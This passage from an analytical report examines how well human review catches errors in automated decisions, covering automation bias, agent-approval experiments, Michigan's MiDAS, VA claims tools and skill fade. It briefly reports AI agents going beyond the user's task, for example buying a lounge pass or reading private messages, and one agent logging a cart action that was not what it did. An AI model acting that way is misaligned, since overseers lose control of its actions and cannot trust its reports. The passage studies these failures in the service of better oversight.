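Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced chose correctly only 45% of the time when the suggestion was wrong,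 compared with 82% when it was right.

Separately, people often miss things that rarely appear, even without a machine's suggestion. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that in a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention.

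Even trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. Errors in the agency's ordinary files are about as rare, at 0.1%. A clerk comparing two dates on a checklist may miss fewer errors than someone searching a cluttered image, but we can't assume the clerk finds nearly all of them.

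A more accurate system still leaves fewer errors after review. At Wolfe's miss rates, a reviewer of 1,000 cases would overlook 35 errors if half of the cases were wrong and only 3 if 1% were. But the same hours of checking would catch 465 errors in the first situation and only 7 in the second.

Having two people search the same image reduces the effect, but slowing people down does not. Kunar and colleagues asked university volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. Volunteers who were falsely told that they were missing more cancers than most people then missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

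Wolfe's group also had some success with blocks of frequent targets and accurate feedback, which resembles the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Planting errors would be a considerable burden, because the agency would have to add about 52 faulty files for every 1,000 real ones to raise the error rate on ordinary files to 5%.

### Approving an agent's actions

People who supervise agents often see a request for permission before each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these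 seven actions.

A second group saw only the ten actions an AI model had singled out, including all seven that went too far. They allowed 46%. Most of these actions went beyond the task, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain this result. Some participants probably liked the proposed actions. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 35% let the assistant read private messages. An approval in this experiment therefore doesn't always mean someone overlooked a problem.

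A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. Yan added some participants to the third group later without random assignment, which makes its result less certain. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

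The first group also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. Using the inequality for when review reduces errors, with c = 0.596 and w = 0.059, approval by people helps only if the agent's error rate e is above

w / (c + w) = 0.059 / 0.655 ≈ 9%.

In the experiment, 39% of the actions went too far, so approval did much more good than harm. If people were equally careless with an agent that went too far in 1% of its actions, they would block more good actions than bad ones. But blocking a useful action usually does less harm than allowing a harmful one, so approval could still be worthwhile for payments or deletions.

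Many users stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. People seldom report an approval that worked, so these numbers don't show how often review fails.

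Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 supervised attempts produced a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

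Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. These studies are small, but they suggest that an agency shouldn't judge its reviewers by their confidence or speed.

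### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without people. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 that started with the computer and were then referred to an investigator (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). A widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier batch of about 22,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

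The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the state didn't run an experiment and the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger or weaker from the start. And 44% is still a very high reversal rate for findings that a person had handled.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of why staff missed these errors. By then the agency had reviewed about half of the cases in which staff had originally been involved. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and so concluded that they had worked during weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made almost the same mistake. An investigator who accepts the averaged wages will confirm the computer's finding, however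 carefully they read the rest of the file.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Intent mattered a great deal because Michigan law imposed a 400% penalty for fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some of the reversed findings may have been right.

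Michigan stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, and a later law requires a person to verify them. This review will prevent errors such as those from averaging only if the reviewer has weekly wage records. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### YouTube without most of its reviewers

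YouTube made the opposite change in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers away from the office. Its software normally flagged videos for people to review, but YouTube now let it remove more of them without a check. Removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first three months of the year to about 11.4 million in the next three. YouTube knew that it would remove more acceptable videos but preferred this to leaving harmful ones up, and it did not penalize most of the affected creators.

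YouTube reported that the number of appeals doubled and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Successful appeals therefore roughly quadrupled, while removals did not quite double. The most likely explanation is that reviewers had been rejecting many of the software's wrong flags, though what people posted may also have changed during the pandemic. YouTube brought back more human review later that year.

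A YouTube reviewer can watch the video and see that it breaks no rule, but Michigan's investigators often had the same quarterly wage data as the computer.

### Review in name only

A person's signature doesn't show that they examined the case. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to the report, software matched each diagnosis against a list of accepted tests and treatments, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches.

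Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and was used mostly for low-cost tests. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. If the figure of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors can't have opened the patients' files, though this alone doesn't show that the refusals were wrong.

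The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns predictions from nH Predict, an algorithm its subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died alleged that the company used these estimates to override doctors and cut off care too early. They also alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, and that the case has no merit. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those about breach of contract and good faith go ahead. Neither court's 2025 ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

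An inspector general's investigation of a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) claims office in Philadelphia provides firmer evidence, although it involves no AI. One employee there gave final approval to about 85,300 disability claims in three years, 19 times the national average for the job. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) found that the employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the role. Of 32 decisions sampled from the first half of 2024, 27 (84%) contained at least one error. Some errors were only procedural, but the inspectors estimated at least $2.2 million in improper payments over those six months. They did not sample other employees' work, so the 84% can't be compared with a normal error rate.

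Managers knew how fast the employee was working. One district director wrote that so many approvals were "not physically possible" for someone doing the real job. But the employee supplied more than 35% of the office's annual target for completed claims, which counted towards the office director's performance rating. The local manager eventually set a limit of eight to ten approvals an hour, without checking whether the employee was opening the necessary documents.

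The employee also passed the quality reviews, which usually covered three random cases a month, less than 1% of the work according to VA OIG. The small sample can't fully explain why the employee passed. If 84% of the decisions contained an error, about 15 of the 18 cases reviewed in six months should have contained one. The quality reviewers must have missed many errors or counted far fewer things as errors than the inspectors did.

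### The veterans' disability claims tool

For disability claims, VA also uses a tool called Automated Decision Support, which gathers records and summarises the evidence. Staff make the final decision, unlike with the automated death-benefit grants. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that such tools take over routine tasks so that employees can concentrate on decisions that need judgement, according to the news site MeriTalk.

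VA first tried the tool on claims for higher payments for high blood pressure, because the criteria were objective. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that the tool's summaries left out blood pressure readings and medicines or contained wrong readings. Staff were supposed to check all the evidence themselves, yet 16 of the 60 decisions sampled (27%) were wrong. The inspectors mainly blamed the guidance given to staff, which set a different standard from VA's own manual.

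VA's internal reviewers had rated the summaries 100% accurate, including ones the inspectors found deficient. A contractor later found deficiencies in every summary it examined. VA had also checked only three of the 183 decisions for quality and found no errors. If 27% of decisions are wrong, three random ones will all be right about 39% of the time, so this result was almost no evidence that the decisions were accurate. VA has since improved the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military.

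Whether accuracy has improved since then depends on the measure and the starting date. At a hearing in spring 2026, Devlin said average processing time had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025, and accuracy was the highest in two years. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* gives the accuracy figure as 93.95%, the share of individual medical issues decided correctly. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that only 83.31% of whole claims were decided correctly, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*.

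Both figures can be right. If each issue has a 94% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a claim with three issues is entirely correct with probability

0.94³ ≈ 83%.

VA prefers the issue-based rate because it shows where the problems are, which is useful for training staff. The claim-based rate counts a whole claim as wrong if it contains one mistake. A veteran with three conditions may care more about the chance that the entire decision is right.

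| Measure | Recent figure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Issues decided correctly | About 94%, with a target of 98% | A claim with one wrong issue can still count as mostly right |
| Claims decided entirely correctly | 83–84% | A claim with one small mistake counts the same as one that is wrong throughout |
| Decisions appealed | About 11% | Veterans may not notice an error or may give up |
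| Pending higher-level reviews | Up 100% since January 2025 | The number also grows if VA decides more claims or handles reviews more slowly |

The last figure comes from Katz (2026), *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, which also describes a veteran whose denial letter cited conditions unrelated to his case and a medical opinion his doctor had never given. The veteran suspected someone had copied text from another person's letter, which could happen with or without the tool.

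Issue-based accuracy was close to 97% in the spring of 2022. VA's press secretary told The War Horse that it had dropped to 90% by the end of the Biden administration before recovering. Officials and critics can therefore describe opposite trends, depending on whether they start from 2025 or 2022. Some observers blame the decline on the inexperience of the roughly 10,000 claims processors VA hired during that period.

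Employees' accounts are less favourable than the official figures. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, an investigation published in November, reports that VA employees say the tool makes mistakes that can cause errors and delay or deny benefits. Representative Nikki Budzinski had told a hearing in July that some employees reported incorrect information from claims technology, according to Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". The tool let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed.

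Such accounts are good evidence that the tool makes mistakes, but they can't show how many get past the staff. The official accuracy rates can't show it either, because they combine claims prepared with and without the tool. VA could find out by randomly assigning similar claims to staff with and without the tool, then having the decisions checked by reviewers who don't know which ones involved it. Until then, the evidence doesn't show whether the tool has improved or reduced accuracy.

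### Appeals after the decision

Appeals can correct only the errors that people challenge. In 2023, private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme, which mostly covers people aged 65 and over, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. The health policy organisation KFF calculated that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed. People insured through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and 44% of those appeals succeeded. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

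As with the Colombian police cartoon, the success rate on appeal is not the error rate for all decisions. Suppose people appeal a share a of the decisions and win a share r of the appeals. If the appeals reach the right result, the share of all decisions that were wrong lies between

a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r).

The error rate is at its lower limit if every decision nobody appealed was right, and at its upper limit if every one was wrong. For the Medicare Advantage refusals, the range is from about 10% to 98%. The same reasoning applies to the 90% alleged in the UnitedHealth case, where the range would be even wider because so few people appealed.

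Appeals also help little if nobody reads them properly. In 2025 many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, in some cases for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people contacted the BBC, and Meta restored several accounts after journalists asked about them. Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. The complaints can't establish an error rate, but the restored accounts suggest that some users got a proper review only through publicity.

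Meanwhile, platforms are cutting the staff who could hear such appeals. TikTok put hundreds of British moderation and safety jobs at risk in August 2025 as it relied more on AI, and Meta announced in March 2026 that it would reduce its use of outside moderators. Meta said people would still handle appeals against disabled accounts, which could protect users if there are enough reviewers and they can see why the software acted.

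In Michigan, appeals gave an early warning. The state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The state later found a similar rate when it reviewed computer-only cases that nobody had appealed. But the auditor also found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, which left many unable to appeal in time. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7% of the total. The review of the rest overturned 43,928, or nearly 70%, according to SBAM, the state's small business association.

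## What happens to the skills of people who stop doing the work

People who stop doing a task may gradually lose the ability to do it (skill fade), and with it the ability to recognise a wrong decision. Bainbridge stressed lack of practice as the reason, but lack of feedback also contributes. People who decide files themselves get feedback when a colleague or recipient complains about a mistake. Someone who watches a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 gets almost none. Organisations also tend to automate the simplest files first, which are the ones recruits used to learn on.

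Finally, an agency loses skills when experienced people leave. Suppose 10% of its clerks leave each year and their replacements have never decided a file by hand. After seven years, only 48% of the staff (0.9^7) would ever have done so. Clerks who have forgotten how may need only a refresher course, but those who never learned have to start from the beginning and may not realise what they don't know.

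### Seven years of correct tax reports

The case closest to routine office work comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, called AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). Some of its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, which lose value over the years. A company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax, and someone has to track the difference, or it grows each year and becomes hard to trace.

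In 2008 AccComp bought software that calculated these amounts and filled in the tax report. It worked so well that, as one accountant put it, "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The tax office had often asked about errors in the old reports, but these questions almost stopped, so the accountants lost that feedback as well as the practice.

AccComp had taken some precautions. The software could show how it had reached a figure, and one accountant, the "key user", attended outside courses and taught the others. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled often tuning out during the internal training. They sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for their contents. Managers didn't test anyone's skills, because the reports were correct and the work took less time.

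Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe skill loss as a vicious circle. People who rely on software pay less attention to the task and gradually understand it less well. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software.

People noticed the loss only because AccComp got rid of the software. In 2015 managers moved everything to one general accounting system, which had no special function for fixed assets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax values, because the accountants hadn't known that the old software did this for them. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's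 report.

AccComp had to hire consultants from the software's supplier to reconstruct the figures. Its accountants studied the old manual and the tax rules, worked through example cases and attended outside training, which was now compulsory. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

One accountant at the firm had long experience with fixed assets but had forgotten how to do parts of the work. Two others, who had joined the department at about the time the software arrived, knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points.

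The evidence comes from interviews, most of them conducted after the events, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. AccComp got seven years of accurate reports from the software, so the evidence doesn't show that buying it was a mistake. But if a change in tax law had made one of the software's rules wrong during that time, the accountants would probably not have noticed.

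### Cancer screening with and without AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

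The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for almost 28 years on average.

The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, and the patients were slightly younger. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report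 how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, as one would expect if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance.

The results with AI are also a reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. If the patients had been similar in both periods, the assisted examinations should have found adenomas in more than 28.4% of them. They found adenomas in only 25.3%, so the later patients may have had fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them also did worse without AI once they had got used to it.

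Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. To rule out other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that period. They think the doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge, and it might be easier to reverse.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

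| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. They also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

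In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", though the doctors may have improved because of three more years of experience. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. So for experienced doctors, skill loss from AI is plausible but far from proven.

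### Learning with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year, according to InfoQ (2026). Some participants had an AI assistant and others did not. They all completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

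The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, the skill people need most when they check an AI system's work. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which is not a significant difference.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also covered a new tool after only a short session, so we can't infer from it what happens to someone who works with AI for years.

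*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI in a study session did better, not worse, on a later test without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Excluding students who had broken the test rules left a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that the gains were concentrated among students who used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they lost access to it.

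A manager can't easily tell from the finished work which of these is happening. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people did worse later without AI than their results with it suggested. Those who had asked for AI help went on to solve 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

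People who use AI may also remember little of the work they hand in. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could recall a line of their own program right afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. A clerk who signs a decision that AI drafted may similarly be unable to explain it when the recipient calls.

Fan concludes that the experiments are too small and specific to show whether AI is weakening skills across society. The experiments do point to a more practical risk for employers, which is that recruits can produce good work with AI for months without learning to do it themselves.

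### Which skills an unsupervised system still needs

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who forget how to change gears because their cars do it automatically. An agency that lets a system decide renewals without supervision still needs people for several jobs, some of which depend more on practice than others.

| Job | What staff must be able to do | What could replace the skill |
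|---|---|---|
| Take over during an outage | Decide ordinary files by hand | Continuing payments at the last approved rate |
| Judge escalated cases | Apply the rules to facts that the form doesn't cover | Very little, but the work itself provides practice |
| Check the audit sample | Reach a decision without relying on the system's answer | A separately written program, if a rule fixes the outcome |
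| Notice that a rule has become wrong | Compare the software's rules with the current law | Partly, test cases linked to the law and outside reviewers |

In an outage, the number of staff may matter more than their skill. If deciding a renewal by hand takes 15 minutes, the agency's million renewals a year would take 250,000 hours, the work of about 150 clerks. If the agency had kept only 50 clerks, they couldn't take over the work, however well trained. The agency would do better to continue everyone's payments and correct the amounts later. It should test this before an outage, because the software that continues the payments may depend on the same computers as the system that decides renewals, and could fail with it.

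The audit needs more skill than it seems. An auditor who has learned the task only from the system's output may check only whether a decision looks like the system's other decisions. AccComp's accountants could probably have confirmed that a tax report was in the usual format, but not that its figures were right. An agency with auditors like this could miss errors for years while reporting a very low error rate.

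Noticing a wrong rule is the hardest skill to maintain because people so rarely use it. They need to know why the rule exists and keep up with the law, even though the software seems to take care of it. AccComp's accountants stopped following changes in the law because their supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. Outsiders sometimes notice a wrong rule, as in the Australian case, but an agency can't count on that.

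Skilled people also have to be available when the agency needs them, as HMRC found when it had too few experienced staff to check employment records.

### Ways to keep people in practice

An agency can ask staff to decide some files without the system's help, for instance by rotating them between assisted and unassisted work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If a reviewer misses planted errors, the agency can give that reviewer a break, a different task or more training.

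Such practice can take a modest amount of staff time. If clerks decided a random 1% of the ordinary renewals by hand, they would handle 9,800 files a year. At 15 minutes each, that is 2,450 hours, the work of one and a half full-time clerks. If 50 clerks shared the files, each would decide about four a week. The agency could instead give them all to five recruits, who would each decide nearly 2,000 ordinary files before moving on to unusual ones.

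The clerks would also get feedback if the agency compared their answers with the system's. If clerks get 1% of the files wrong and the system 0.1%, clerks would make about 98 mistakes and the system about 10. Clerks would therefore learn something from most disagreements, and a few would reveal a fault in the system. The agency would have to settle each disagreement before issuing a decision, so that the clerks' practice didn't harm recipients.

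There is little evidence that regular practice without AI preserves skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose such measures but do not test them, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues leave how to manage skill loss to future research. The Polish study offers some indirect evidence, because the doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If AI caused the drop in detection, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese results are more encouraging, but neither study compared doctors who had regular unaided practice with doctors who had none.

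There is better evidence for changing how AI helps people who are learning. Fan describes a randomised trial of about 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A second group, whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better on the practice problems and not detectably worse on the exam. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

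These results support letting a recruit decide a file before seeing the system's answer. They come from schoolwork and conversation practice, so an agency would still have to test whether the method works for benefit decisions.

An agency can test whether its staff could still do the work themselves by adapting an experiment from *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026). Novice programmers spent 90 minutes building a course-scheduling application with AI. The experimenter then switched off the AI without warning, planted a fault in the part that enrolled students, and gave them 30 minutes to fix it by hand. A benefits agency could do the same with copies of old files, some with a wrong rule applied, and count the faults its clerks find. AccComp never ran such a test, so it learned from its clients and the tax office that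 its staff had lost their skills.

AccComp's recovery shows that people can relearn a skill, but slowly and with outside help. The accountants could also study old records in the software they had stopped using, and the software's supplier was still in business. An agency that chooses to let a skill lapse therefore needs a fallback that lasts much longer than a short outage, possibly a year or more, while people relearn the work.

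## A better test for running AI unsupervised

Before an organisation stops checking a task, it needs to know what errors would do and how it would deal with them. It can ask seven questions, each with an answer that someone can measure:

1. How bad is the worst plausible error? The agency in the running example can estimate the loss to the person hit hardest, in money or in weeks without income, as well as the average loss.
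2. Can staff undo the error before it does harm? They can compare the days a correction takes with the days until the harm, such as the date the rent is due.
3. Who would notice, and how soon? Managers can trace old errors, or plant new ones, and count the days until somebody reports them.
4. Can one defect hit many cases? The number at risk is the cases decided per day times the days until someone would stop the system.
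5. Can the system recognise unusual cases? Auditors can take the unusual files from a random sample and count how many the system had flagged.
6. What changes would void the test results? Staff can list the laws, forms, data sources and manual checks that the results depend on, and make a named person responsible for reporting changes to each.
7. Who can take over? Clerks can decide a day's files without the system while someone records the hours and the errors.

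Canada's impact levels and the Google DeepMind delegation framework also cover severity and reversibility, but Canada's scoring lets a department offset a grave consequence with an unrelated safeguard, such as consulting the public. A good answer to one of these questions should make up for a bad answer to another only if it reduces the same harm. A severe error may be tolerable if staff reliably correct it in time, and slow discovery may be tolerable if the system decides ten cases a month.

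Routineness still helps because frequent, similar cases with written rules make most of these measurements easy. A foundation that awards ten research grants a year can't estimate an error rate, and its staff may not even agree on what counts as an error. But repetition doesn't make an error milder or easier to undo, and the high volume that makes testing easy also means a defect affects more people.

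### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system's decision is wrong, L the loss that a correction would avoid, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L for the errors that the reviewer misses, plus c. The review is therefore worth its cost if

p × d × L > c.

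Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agency's reviewers catch 60% of errors, each correction avoids a £900 loss, and a review costs £4. Reviewing an ordinary file with a 0.1% chance of error avoids an expected loss of £0.54, while reviewing an unusual file with a 20% chance of error avoids an expected loss of £108.

| Files reviewed in a year | Cost | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
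| All 1,000,000 | £4 million | about £2.7 million | about −£1.3 million |
| The 20,000 unusual files | £80,000 | about £2.2 million | about +£2.1 million |
| Half of the unusual files | £40,000 | about £1.1 million | about +£1.0 million |

A manager who knew only the overall error rate of 0.5% would calculate a benefit of £2.69 a file and might decide against any review.

If the agency recognises only half of its unusual files, it forgoes about £1 million a year, so it could spend up to that much on finding the rest. It can also accept many false alarms, because each extra unusual file that reaches a reviewer is worth £104 after the cost of the review, while each ordinary file sent by mistake wastes £3.46. A broad rule, such as flagging every change of address, therefore saves money if it sends reviewers fewer than about 30 ordinary files for each extra unusual one.

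An unusual file may well take more than £4 of a clerk's time, but if £4 pays for five minutes, even an hour costs £48, which is less than £108. The rule also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, and it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors in all files, although people tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare. Both simplifications make reviewing ordinary files look better than it is.

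*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a fuller version for software that reads financial documents. An organisation chooses the confidence threshold that minimises the sum of losses on automatically accepted documents, losses that remain after review, and the cost of reviewing. It must also keep errors below separate caps. If no threshold meets every cap, the system doesn't qualify to run alone, and nobody may loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. The proposal is theoretical and includes no measurements.

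### Severe harms need a cap

The £900 is an average, and different harms can produce the same average. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors on ordinary files cost the recipient £400, and the hundredth causes a household to lose its home, a harm the agency values at £50,400. The average is still £900, so under the cost rule the agency would leave the ordinary files unchecked. About ten households a year (1% of 980 errors) would lose their homes and bear more than half of the total loss, while the agency kept the savings.

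An organisation should therefore set a limit on severe harm first and use the cost rule only within that limit. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still score well on average. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. They cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

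Testing can rarely show that a system meets such a strict limit. By the rule of three, the agency would need three million files, or three years of renewals, without a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The agency can more easily remove the system's ability to cause the harm, for instance by letting it renew payments but not stop them.

### Escalation by confidence

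The cost rule needs an error probability for each file, and a confidence score might supply it. In selective prediction, a system decides the cases that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. A stricter threshold usually makes the automated decisions more accurate, but the system makes fewer of them.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence score on one small language model. Nearly all of the 10,705 test questions required a fact from a given passage, and the model answered 81% of them correctly. Alves and Vermeersch, who work for the company Egen AI, wanted the automated answers to be 95% accurate. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state could automate 62.1% of the answers at that level, while the best classifier that used only the text could automate 22.7%. No threshold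 on the model's own stated confidence reached the target.

The model's stated confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the answers were right. But it took only eight values and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, a system that gave each of the agency's files a 99.5% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which files to check.

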